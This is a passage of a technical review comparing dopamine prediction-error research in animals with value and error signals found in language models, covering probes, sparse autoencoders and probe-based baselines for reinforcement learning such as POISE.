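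A cell that encoded discounted value would fire differently from a goal-progress cell. A goal-progress cell tuned to the halfway point fires at that stage on both a four-step and a twelve-step route. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and a reward of 1, the value at the halfway point is 0.81 on the shorter route but 0.53 on the longer one. Most goal-progress cells also stop firing once the mouse has passed their preferred stage, whereas value keeps rising until the reward.

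El-Gaby and colleagues used identical rewards throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the cells would respond differently to a smaller or less certain reward. Different cells cover different stages of the route, so a weighted sum of their activity can approximate almost any curve along it, including one that looks like value. A linear probe could therefore extract a convincing value signal from a population in which no cell represents value. A researcher would have to change the size or probability of the reward while keeping the route the same to test whether the signal tracks value.

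### The retrospective challenge

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival account of dopamine called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). Temporal difference learning estimates how much reward will follow a cue, whereas ANCCR works backwards from a reward to the cues that came before it. In ANCCR, dopamine signals whether an event is likely to be a cause or effect of something that matters to the animal.

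*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two experimentally. Mice first learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. Then one group began to receive extra water without warning, between presentations of the odour. Another group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. In both groups, odour A still led to water 75% of the time and now preceded half of all rewards.

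A simple measure based on how often odour A precedes a reward therefore predicts the same change in both groups. But the mice that received the extra water without a cue licked less in response to A, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When odour C came before the extra water, licking in response to A stayed steady and the dopamine response fell much less. Qian and colleagues report that ANCCR does not reproduce this difference.

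In a temporal difference model, unannounced water makes the waiting period itself more valuable, so the odour adds less value. But the prediction depends on how the model represents the wait. A model with no states for the waiting period predicts no change in either group, while one that times the whole task perfectly predicts a drop in both. A representation between these extremes fits the data. Qian and colleagues designed their best version by hand, but recurrent neural networks that they trained with temporal difference learning developed a similar one.

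*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January 2026, replies in defence of the retrospective account. It argues that mice may treat odours A and C as partly equivalent because both precede the same reward. As long as every reward follows one odour or the other, this shared association would preserve the response to A. Unannounced rewards would weaken the association. If so, both accounts can explain the main result.

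*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (February 2026) reports that the amount mice learned from each cue-reward pairing was proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so total learning over an hour stays about the same. A standard model that changes its estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error on each trial would predict faster learning from more frequent rewards. One could make the learning rate depend on the interval, but prediction error alone does not explain why it should depend on it. The result challenges the standard rule for how much an error changes an estimate more directly than the existence of prediction errors.

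*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) discusses the role of these errors in learning associations that go beyond value.

### A circuit that computes the difference

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) propose a circuit in which dopamine neurons and D1 neurons subtract an earlier value from a later one. D1 neurons are cells in the striatum that carry the D1 dopamine receptor and send signals back to the midbrain.

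In the first experiment, mice learning about odours received optogenetic stimulation of dopamine axons instead of water rewards. Over training, the activity of D1 neurons during the task changed, and the dopamine neurons developed responses that resembled temporal difference errors. In the second experiment, untrained mice received various patterns of D1 neuron stimulation. Their dopamine neurons responded with a rapid increase followed by a delayed decrease, which amounts to adding the current input and subtracting the recent one.

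Suppose the circuit takes 0.9 times the current D1 activity and subtracts the activity one step earlier. If D1 activity goes 0, 0, 1, 1, the output is 0, 0, 0.9, −0.1. The output bursts when value jumps and is close to zero when value holds steady. The 0.9 is the discount factor, so the balance between the increase and the decrease could determine how much an animal discounts delayed rewards. Because untrained mice already had this response, the subtraction seems to be built into the circuit, while the values that pass through it are learned.

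*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) collected reactions from other neuroscientists. Nathaniel Daw considered the work strong support for the prediction-error account. Kauê Costa pointed out that the researchers had measured facial expressions rather than choices, and that other brain regions could have contributed because the mice were awake. Namboodiri said the results do not entirely rule out ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the current and previous state. The circuit is thus good evidence that dopamine neurons compute a difference over time, but weaker evidence about what they subtract.

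### Experiments that separate the explanations

Some researchers already refer to "dopamine neurons" in language models. The animal experiments suggest what evidence would justify the name, and the last column of the table gives possible counterparts for an agent.

| Experiment in animals | What it distinguishes | Possible counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting an expected reward | A prediction error from a response to reward | Replace an expected success message with a neutral one and look for a drop |
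| Blocking | Learning from errors from learning by pairing | Add a new cue to one that already predicts success, then test the new cue alone |
| Jumps, pauses and changes of speed | Value from change in value | Complete several steps of a task at once, or spread the same progress over more turns |
| Varying the reward on a fixed route | Value from progress | Keep the task the same and change what success is worth |
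| Stimulating the signal | A cause of learning from a by-product | Raise the signal when a reward is fully expected and check whether later estimates change |
| Suppressing the signal at a cue | An error from a prediction | Suppress it at a predictive cue and test both blocking and second-order learning |
| Tracing the circuit | A computed difference from a signal that resembles one | Find where the model holds successive values and whether a later component subtracts them |

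Testing omissions and jumps requires only recording the activations and controlling the text, so researchers can do it with any open-weight model. Testing blocking and stimulation also requires the model to learn something, either within a single context or through further training.

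## Prediction errors inside language models

The search for prediction errors in language models began with *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), which gave the open-weight model Llama 3 70B a simple game with two choices per episode. The first choice, left or right, led to an "apple" or an "orange" and earned no points. The second choice, also left or right, ended the episode and earned points that depended on both choices. The prompt recorded every earlier episode and its points. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using that record.

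Each game lasted 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. Over 100 games, the model often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. The researchers checked which of three simple learners best predicted the larger model's choices. A Q-learner, which updates action values through prediction errors, had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, where lower is better. A version that considered only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and one that repeated earlier choices did worse than chance. The model made about 4,600 choices itself, so the Q-learner gave each one, on average, a probability about 3% higher in relative terms than the immediate-reward version did.

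### A feature that resembles an error

Demircan and colleagues looked inside the model using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features, ideally with one meaning each. They trained one autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers and compared the features with the prediction errors of the fitted Q-learner. The best match, a feature in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. This feature also jumped when the payoffs or the effects of the first choice changed midway through a game, as a prediction error should.

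A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and it is somewhat inflated because it is the highest among many candidates. The researchers also averaged the learner's errors over the last four transitions, partly because that matched the activations well, and they read the hidden states just before each choice. The feature may therefore summarise recent surprises, but the experiment doesn't show that it responds when the points arrive, which is when a dopamine neuron would fire.

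Switching off the error feature lowered the model's scores and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. Switching off the feature in the same layer that was least correlated with the errors did not make the choices less like a Q-learner's, but this is a weak control because such a feature may do nothing in this game. A better control would be a feature that influences the output as much but is unrelated to the errors. Forcing the error feature to −10 also weakened the match between later features and the Q-learner's action values. However, the features of these autoencoders are never negative, so this pushed the model into a state it would not normally reach.

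The correlations were higher in a second task, in which the model read about 50 Q-learning agents exploring a 5×5 grid and predicted their moves. It predicted better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones. Several features correlated with the agents' errors at 0.75 or more. Switching off four of them clearly reduced the model's accuracy, while switching off control features made little difference. However, the model chose none of the moves. The features describe the learning of an agent in a text, which helps the model predict the text but differs from learning from its own rewards.

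The third task had no rewards. The model read a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on a network of 15 points in three clusters. Temporal difference learning can still estimate how often each point will come up in the future, using visits in place of rewards. Features correlated with the errors of such a learner at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for the surprise of a learner that only counted transitions. The best possible accuracy at predicting the next word was 25%, and switching off the best-matching feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

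This result suggests that training on text might produce error-like signals because they help a model learn the structure of a sequence while reading it, so such a signal need not be about reward. In the first game, a reward prediction error should move in opposite directions for surprisingly high and surprisingly low payoffs, whereas general surprise would rise for both. A simple extension of the experiment could distinguish the two.

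### Learning from rewards in the prompt

Later work has made it less clear how much language models learn from rewards in their context. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave models their own earlier answers along with numerical scores. The answers improved as this record of answers and scores grew, and the paper describes this as reinforcement learning during use.

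*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores caused the improvement. On programming problems and simulated science tasks, models improved almost as much when the scores were reversed, random or missing. In a stricter comparison, six models attempted programming problems given the same stored attempts but different scores. In 14 of 360 model-problem pairs, the model improved more with true scores than with either random or reversed ones. In another 133, it improved but did not meet this condition, and in 213 it did not improve. Ties counted against the true scores, so the 133 include problems that a model solves regardless of the scores.

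They also found that showing Qwen3.5-9B a stored program that had failed raised the log-probability of that program by 0.416 per token. Adding a score changed this effect by at most 0.058, which was in the right direction but only 14% as large as the effect of showing the program. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised the share of exact repeats from 3.0% to 13.2%, a far larger increase than any score produced.

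These findings are consistent with the Llama result. In the two-choice game, only the points distinguish left from right, so a model can't improve without using them. With a programming problem, a model can judge earlier attempts or draw on them without using the scores. Most agent work is more like programming than the game, so even a model that can learn from prediction errors may rarely need to.

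A model can also use scores without computing a temporal difference error. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, prove that, with suitable weights, a simplified attention layer can add this quantity to the current hidden state:

(η/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the i-th of N earlier answers, rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the average score and η is the step size. The update moves the model towards answers that scored above average. REINFORCE, a basic method for training policies, works this way, and GRPO similarly compares each reward with an average. The update uses neither an estimate of a state's value nor a next state.

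The proof shows what attention could do, but it doesn't establish that trained models do it. Kaneko and Baldwin found that in five open-weight models, answers with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.74 on reading and mathematics tasks. However, they listed the answers from lowest to highest score, so position may explain part of the pattern. Rank correlations don't measure the size of an effect, so the result is compatible with the small effects that Kwon and colleagues measured.

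Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a third possibility in a small transformer trained to solve new mazes after reading a record of someone exploring them. In open grids, it often went straight to the reward when the record showed the explorer reaching it only once. A probe could read the value of each position from the transformer's activations, more accurately when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance instead of the number of moves. The network seemed to have built a map, and it chose its moves by the direction of the goal.

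In branching mazes, the probe could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward, although the network could reach the reward from much further away. The network appeared to mark which recorded moves lay on the route from the entrance to the reward. Off that route, it headed back towards the entrance by default. The network learned from reward very quickly, and its activations contained something that looked like value, but the analysis found no sign that it used value estimates to choose its moves.

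Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory studies the dopamine circuit, told Mesa that animals, too, use mechanisms besides prediction errors for reward learning.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for reward signals in mathematical reasoning instead of games. They report a "reward subsystem" of value neurons, which predict success, and dopamine neurons, which predict changes in the chance of success. A neuron here means one entry of the hidden state.

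To find value neurons, they trained a probe, a small two-layer network, with temporal-difference learning to predict success from the model's hidden states. They ranked the hidden-state entries by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and removed the lowest-ranked. Removing 99% of the entries hardly changed the probe's AUROC, measured after the model had read a problem but before it began to answer. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that leaves about 36 of 3,584 entries.

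The other entries may also carry the information, in which case any few dozen might do as well. The consistency of the selection is better evidence. A base model shared about 44% of its selected 1% with each of two versions trained further by reinforcement learning, compared with 1% expected by chance. The signal therefore exists before reinforcement learning, as the welfare axis does.

The value neurons' predictions are less impressive. Before the answer begins, every attempt at a problem has the same hidden state, so the AUROC can reflect only differences between problems. It averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length scored higher than the value neurons on both sets (0.77 to 0.71 and 0.65 to 0.63). The comparison also slightly favoured the value neurons, because it used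 the pruning level that gave them the best score. At the end of an answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the signal may reflect confidence in a finished answer.

The probe's training also does not show that the model's own estimates are consistent from step to step, because temporal difference training pushes the probe's outputs towards consistency whatever the activations contain.

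To find dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a second probe on the prediction errors they had estimated for each paragraph from sampled completions. Its input was the average hidden state over the paragraph. They trained and tested it only on paragraphs where the estimated chance of success had changed by more than 0.3.

Filtering makes sense because small changes in sampled estimates are mostly noise. But the filter also removes ordinary paragraphs, where a true error signal should stay close to zero, so the test can't show whether the measured signal does. Even with the filter, the average rank correlation across layers was only 0.281. It was lower at the other thresholds tested, falling to 0.152 when the filter kept every change above 0.1.

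Another problem is that, before training the probe, the researchers rescaled each entry using its average and spread across the whole response, including later paragraphs. The readings could therefore contain some information about how the solution continued, which a model does not have while it is writing.

A more basic difficulty is that a probe trained to output prediction errors will find anything that correlates with them. A plain value signal does. With no discount and no reward until the end, the error of an exact value function is the new value minus the old one, and it is uncorrelated with the old value. The correlation between the new value and the error is then

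standard deviation of the errors / standard deviation of the new values

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the values one of 0.35, a signal equal to the new value correlates with the error at 0.29, even if the model never subtracts the old value. The reported correlation is therefore about what one might expect from a model that encodes value but computes no errors. The wording of a paragraph could also produce a correlation, since the text a model generates often mentions a breakthrough or a mistake.

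To show how the signal behaves, Xu and colleagues plotted a single entry, number 1,517 in layer 5. It peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made an error. These are a few chosen examples, although the entry was also among the top 50 in its layer on a second set of problems.

### Choosing steps with the probe

Using the probe for dopamine neurons to guide a search can improve a model's answers. After each paragraph, the model generated four candidates for the next, and the search kept the one with the highest probe score. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved, averaged over three models.

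| How the next paragraph was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single response without random sampling | 61.3 |
| Log-ratio between trained and base model | 63.5 |
| Random choice among four | 66.1 |
| Model's own probability that the candidate is correct | 67.3 |
| Dopamine probe | 72.3 |

The probe scored highest on all three models, and on a second set of problems it solved 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random choice. The size of the gain is less certain, because random choice, which is ordinary sampling, beat the single response by almost five points. Details of text generation can therefore matter nearly as much as the probe. For the Llama model, a majority vote over complete answers did almost as well as the probe, at 54.2% against 54.6%.

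The search also can't show that the probe reads errors instead of values. All four candidates continue the same text, so the value before the continuation is the same for each, and subtracting it doesn't change their order. As with the robot policy π0.5, an outside procedure, not the model, chooses among the candidates.

### What happens without value neurons

The evidence for the stronger claim that models depend on value neurons comes from setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.2% of the problems before the change, and the table shows its percentage accuracy afterwards. The last column shows the results when the entries are selected by Wanda, a standard method based on the size of their weights and activations.

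| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random entries removed | Wanda entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

Removing entries selected by a probe for the next token, a task unrelated to reward, also made almost no difference. The value neurons clearly matter to the model, but the drop in accuracy seems too large to be explained by the loss of a value estimate. A model that could no longer estimate its chance of success should abandon good approaches and persist with bad ones, but it should still be able to do arithmetic. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the model has stopped working properly.

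Xu and colleagues tested for general damage by asking the model factual questions. With the value neurons in layer 2 removed, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about 40 points. This rules out a complete breakdown, at least in layer 2. But factual answers are short, and mathematics solutions can run to hundreds of tokens, so a small disturbance at each token could accumulate. Tasks that require long outputs but no reasoning, such as copying a passage, would make a better comparison.

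The other worry is that the selected entries are just large ones. The researchers also removed entries in layer 2 that earlier work had identified as unusually large or influential. The most damaging of these removals lowered accuracy to 65.8%, whereas removing value neurons lowered it to 37.0%, so the known outliers alone do not explain the effect in that layer. The more dramatic result in layer 5 has no such control. Xu and colleagues still list activation size as a possible confound, along with whether a probe trained on other responses would select the same entries. They credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results. Removing other entries of the same typical size in every layer would directly test whether size explains the effect.

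### Experiments on brains and on models

Recordings from dopamine neurons have fairly close counterparts in language models. The experiments that ruled out other explanations mostly do not.

| Experiment in animals | Closest result in language models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Response moves from reward to cue | Demircan and colleagues' feature partly follows a learner whose errors move this way | A record of the response moving over episodes |
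| Omitted reward | Xu and colleagues' example neuron dips at mistakes | A dip when an expected reward fails to appear and nothing else happens |
| Blocking | None | The whole experiment |
| Jumps, pauses and changes of speed | None | The whole experiment |
| Different reward on the same route | Demircan and colleagues changed payoffs during a game | A comparison of value, error and surprise after the change |
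| Stimulating the signal | Demircan and colleagues forced a feature to −10 | Raising it when a reward is fully expected, then testing what the model has learned |
| Suppressing the signal at a cue | Demircan and colleagues switched features off before every choice | Suppression at one cue, followed by tests of blocking and second-order learning |
| Tracing the circuit | Removing value neurons disrupts an example dopamine neuron | A component that subtracts one value from another |

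The evidence in the entry on circuits is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues removed the top 20% of value neurons before checking the dopamine neuron, but removing just 1% had severely impaired a similar model. That much damage might change almost any signal in a later layer. Removing a random 20% of neurons had little effect on the dopamine neuron, but it would also have damaged the model less.

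Unlike a missing reward, the mistakes in the second row are new text. In a mathematics solution, the signal dips while the model is writing a wrong step, so it could be responding to that step.

*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from two macaques playing a version of the two-choice game, in which each first choice usually led to one outcome but occasionally to the other. Suppose a monkey goes left, ends up where right usually leads, and gets a large reward. A simple Q-learner becomes more likely to go left again, but an animal that knows where each choice usually leads should go right. Value signals in the caudate, part of the striatum, reversed after such rare transitions, which indicates knowledge of the task's structure.

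Llama's game had no rare transitions, so both kinds of learner would make similar choices. A good fit to a Q-learner is therefore weak evidence that the model learns like one. Adding rare transitions to the first step would separate the two explanations, and only requires changing the prompt.

Replication also matters. Independent teams replicated the early monkey results in rodents, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Demircan and colleagues studied only one model and trained a separate autoencoder for each task, so they did not establish that one internal feature serves as an error signal across tasks. Xu and colleagues studied several models but identified their dopamine neurons using only mathematics tasks.

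### Learning in the context and in the weights

An error signal has a purpose only if it changes later estimates. In a language model, that could happen in two places.

Within a context, an activation can influence what follows, because later tokens can read the hidden states of earlier ones. The model might compute an error when it reads a reward and use it when it next evaluates the same choice. But it does not have to, since the whole record is still in the prompt. The average of n payoffs obeys

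Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + (rₙ − Vₙ₋₁)/n

If an option has given rewards of 4, 8 and 9, a learner that corrects its estimate by this rule goes from 4 to 6 to 7. A model that averages all the rewards in its context gets the same three estimates. An animal can't reread its past rewards, so it has more need of a running estimate. The model's choices would look as if prediction errors had produced them, even though it never computed one. Evidence for prediction errors in a language model therefore has to come from its activations, and particularly from interventions on them.

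Some independent evidence supports error-driven learning within a context. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) discusses an argument based on structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recently encountered sentence structure. If prediction errors cause priming, it should be stronger when the verb rarely takes that structure. Earlier researchers used evidence of this effect to argue that models learn from errors as they process text. However, these errors concern grammar rather than reward.

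The dopamine neurons that Xu and colleagues describe track changes in a solution's chance of success as the model writes it. This requires no learning, so the neurons are not yet evidence of either kind of learning. They would count as a learning signal only if their activity changed how the model evaluates a similar step later.

A language model's weights change only during training, when the algorithm computes the error from sampled rewards, as GRPO does. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), a model samples eight answers, and the update for each depends on the difference between its reward, minus any penalty, and the average for the other seven. Raising an internal value signal during training could affect how the update spreads through the network, but it would not change this difference. By contrast, stimulating an animal's dopamine neurons changes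 what it learns.

The same study uses a control from animal research that could help test internal signals. One copy of a model earns rewards that depend on its answers, while a second copy receives the same rewards, episode by episode, whatever it answers. A signal that only tracks how much reward has arrived should change equally in both copies. A signal that represents action values should come to favour the rewarded answer only in the first copy, though that result would not show whether the signal had contributed to the learning.

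An agent's weights are fixed after training, so it keeps what it learns from a failed test only while the test result, or a note about it, remains in the context.

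## Using the model's own signals for credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to a reward. If researchers can read a value estimate from a policy's activations, they can use it to assign credit during training, whether or not the policy itself uses the estimate.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO therefore gives every token in a successful attempt a credit of 0.75, even tokens that made success less likely, and every token in a failed attempt a credit of −0.25.

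Value estimates allow finer distinctions between actions. In the invented bug-fixing run, the value rose from 0.5 to 0.6, fell to 0.2, and rose again to 0.55 before the final patch succeeded. The table compares three ways of assigning credit to each action.

| Action | Reward minus starting value | Reward minus value just before the action | Value after minus value before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the file | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
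| Rewrites a function and breaks other tests | +0.50 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Undoes the rewrite and isolates the bug | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.35 |
| Changes one line and submits | +0.50 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

Only the last column penalises the harmful rewrite. But that penalty depends entirely on the estimates, because the column uses the actual reward only for the final action. In the other two columns, every action's credit is the actual reward minus an estimate, so errors in the estimate do much less harm.

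### Baselines

A basic policy-gradient method makes each sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward. For a prompt x and a response y, the average update is

E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of y. A baseline b is a number that the method subtracts from the reward first. If b does not depend on the response, this leaves the average update unchanged:

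E[b ∇ log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

A good baseline makes individual updates less noisy. Suppose a model has two equally likely ways to word an answer, and both earn a reward of 1 for being correct. Without a baseline, each update favours whichever wording the model happened to sample, and these changes cancel out only over many updates. With a baseline of 1, every update is zero, as it should be when neither wording is better.

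The baseline is usually the value of the prompt, meaning the policy's average reward on it. PPO estimates this value with a critic, which requires extra memory, while GRPO averages the rewards of a group of responses, which requires sampling many responses to the same prompt.

### Reading a baseline from the policy

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) estimate the baseline from activations that training already computes. Their method, POISE, uses a linear probe to predict a success rate between 0 and 1 from three kinds of input: the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt, the same average over the last few tokens of the reasoning, and three statistics about the entropy of the model's token probabilities. For Qwen3-4B, these inputs total 5,123 numbers.

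The probe's prediction depends on the response, so it can't serve as a baseline for that same response. For example, a perfect probe would predict 1 for each correct response and 0 for each incorrect one. Every reward minus its baseline would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

POISE avoids this by sampling two responses to each prompt and computing the baseline for each from the other's activations. The two responses are independent given the prompt, so the average update stays correct. The probe also learns to predict one response's reward from the other's activations, so the best it can do is estimate how often the policy succeeds on that prompt.

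Choi and colleagues' full method averaged 50.1% accuracy on seven sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 40.7% without the swap, when each response's baseline came from that response itself.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that probes of coding agents tend to detect mainly a task's difficulty. This is not a drawback when the probe provides a baseline for a whole response, because the probe then needs to estimate how difficult the task is for the current policy.

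### Accuracy and training time

Choi and colleagues compared POISE with DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO that samples eight responses per prompt. The table shows each method's average percentage accuracy on the seven mathematics sets and the approximate training time it needed to reach similar performance on the same hardware.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | POISE | DAPO hours | POISE hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
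| Qwen3-4B | 25.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 49 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.8 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 24 | 18 |

POISE reached about the same accuracy as DAPO in roughly three quarters of the time. Much of the time difference arises because DAPO learns nothing from a group of responses that are all right or all wrong, so it discards the group and samples more prompts to fill the batch. POISE can use every pair of responses, because even when both get the same reward, each response's reward still differs from its predicted success rate.

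POISE also covers more prompts with the same number of responses. For a batch of B responses with m per prompt and a fixed baseline, Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the update, a measure of its noise, is

(1/B) Σ_w + (m/B) Σ_b

Σ_w is the variation among responses to the same prompt, and Σ_b is the variation between prompts. Cutting the responses per prompt from eight to two divides the second term by four. Another experiment, which held the baseline fixed, supported the formula. Updates from eight responses per prompt were noisier at every step than updates from one response per prompt on eight times as many prompts.

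The savings over DAPO alone therefore don't show that the activations provide a good estimate. A comparison with RLOO is more informative because RLOO also samples two responses per prompt, but uses each response's reward as the baseline for the other. For a prompt that the policy solves a quarter of the time, this baseline is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, whereas a good probe would predict about 0.25 every time.

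Qwen3-4B averaged 58.7% on two benchmarks before training on instruction-following tasks. After training, it averaged 58.4% with RLOO, 60.8% with DAPO and 62.3% with POISE. The smaller DeepSeek model averaged 34.1%, 35.3% and 36.9%, respectively, after training with the same methods. The probe therefore seems to improve scores beyond any effect of using two responses per prompt.

POISE also scored slightly higher than PPO with a full-sized critic after training on six kinds of task. With Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1% across 17 benchmarks and PPO averaged 57.2%. With an OLMo model, the averages were 49.9% and 49.3%. The lead with Qwen came mainly from logic puzzles, where POISE scored 22.3% and PPO scored 13.5%. In every other domain, the two were within two points of each other.

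PPO's critic estimated a value at every token, as in the middle column of the bug-fixing table, while POISE gives every token in a response the same credit. The similar results suggest that the per-token baseline helped little here, or that errors in the critic's estimates offset the benefit.

### The probe and a separate value model

Choi and colleagues also tested how well the probe predicts success rates on new problems, measuring each rate over eight attempts. For Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured rates, compared with 0.68 for a separate value model fine-tuned from the same language model on the same data. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 and the lower average error in 16.

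The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the value model received only the prompt, while the probe also used a response. A response reveals a lot about a problem's difficulty. In a test of the separate inputs, the full probe had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for hidden states from the prompt alone.

The amount of data matters too. Both methods had 4,096 training examples, which may be enough for a linear probe but too few for a model with billions of parameters. On one coding dataset, the value model's correlation was only 0.06. When Choi and colleagues kept training a value model on the data accumulated during a reinforcement learning run, it became slightly more accurate than the probe. The probe's main advantage is therefore that it gives good estimates quickly and with little training.

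A simpler signal, the average entropy of the token probabilities, also provided much of the information. It measures how uncertain the model was while writing, and had a correlation of 0.78 on its own. In full training runs on mathematics, a baseline that used only entropy statistics led to 46.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for hidden states from the reasoning and 50.1% for all inputs together.

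### Choosing among candidate answers

Researchers can use the same kind of information without changing the policy. They sample several answers, score each one from the model's hidden states and keep the best. Xu and colleagues used their dopamine probe in a similar way to choose paragraphs. The scoring adds little computation, because the model has already produced the hidden states.

*Internal Value Functions* (2025) applies this idea to partly written solutions. The method estimates from the hidden states how likely a solution is to reach the correct answer, without sampling any continuations. On difficult reasoning benchmarks, it matched or outperformed separate process reward models, which grade a solution's steps from its text, and it used much less compute. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) similarly scores complete solutions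 from their hidden states.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, describe a hidden-state reward model in more detail. It takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and passes the sequence through a small transformer with about 2 million parameters, which outputs one score for the whole solution. To train it, they sampled 64 solutions per problem and labelled each as correct or incorrect. For every pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j to the same problem, the loss is

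log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

where s is the score. The loss falls as the correct solution's score rises above the incorrect one's. Because both solutions answer the same problem, estimating its difficulty does not help. This model therefore has to learn the differences between attempts that POISE can do without.

Li and Zhu tested it with four sizes of Qwen3 on four mathematics benchmarks, using it to choose one of eight solutions to each problem. It matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-based verifier in 15 of the 16 settings. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model did about as well on school mathematics but better on the harder benchmarks, especially competition problems.

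The hidden-state model did only slightly better than simple rules for choosing a solution. Li and Zhu also tried choosing the shortest solution, choosing the one with the highest total log-probability, and using several similar scores. Compared with the best of these rules in each setting, the hidden-state model was better in 12 settings, equal in two and worse in two, with an average gain of about 0.6 percentage points. This comparison favors the simple rules, since nobody would know in advance which one would work best in each setting.

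The model also often fails to choose a correct solution when one is available. With Llama-3.2-1B on the MATH-500 benchmark, at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 61.4% of problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 30.1%.

How well the scores work depends on when the hidden states are read. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-4B writes a long deliberation before the answer. The within-problem AUROC was 0.67 using hidden states from the whole text and 0.88 using only those from after the deliberation. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during deliberation often reflect a temporary mistake or doubt that the model later resolves. The higher AUROC may reflect only confidence in a settled answer, so it doesn't show that the activations contain good value estimates earlier in a run, when they would be most useful for assigning credit to individual steps.

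### A critic made from the model's features

A probe trained on outcomes is a critic. Researchers choose its target, collect the rewards and fit its weights, and the policy supplies only the features. In POISE, the probe's output affects how the policy's weights are updated, but the policy does not receive that output when it generates a response. POISE's success therefore supports only the information reading.

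Choi and colleagues found that larger neural networks gave no higher correlation than linear regression, so the information is easy to extract, though the policy may not use it. They fitted separate probes for mathematics, code and the remaining domains when training on six kinds of task, so those results don't show that a single internal estimate works for every task.

Comparisons with text-based verifiers do not establish that the information exists only inside the policy. On school mathematics, Li and Zhu's hidden-state model had a within-problem AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.52 for a text verifier of similar size. But the text verifier had to learn to process mathematics from scratch, whereas the hidden states came from a model that could already do this.

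A stronger model that reads the text can close such a gap. In Kirin's experiment on the openings of answers, the hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.758 across questions, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies, but it did not beat the fine-tuned language model. A useful control for POISE would fit the same probe to a different language model's activations as that model reads the policy's responses. If this probe predicted the policy's success equally well, the estimate would not depend on anything specific to the policy.

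### Keeping up with a changing policy

As training improves the policy, the value of each prompt rises, so old estimates become too low. Training may also change how the activations represent difficulty. POISE addresses both problems by refitting its probe to a buffer of recent responses at every step.

In the mathematics run with Qwen3-4B, the average reward rose from about 0.35 to 0.70, and the average prediction rose from about 0.30 to between 0.70 and 0.75. After early training, subtracting the baseline removed around 30% of the variance in rewards. Even an exact baseline could not remove all of this variance, because attempts at the same problem can have different outcomes.

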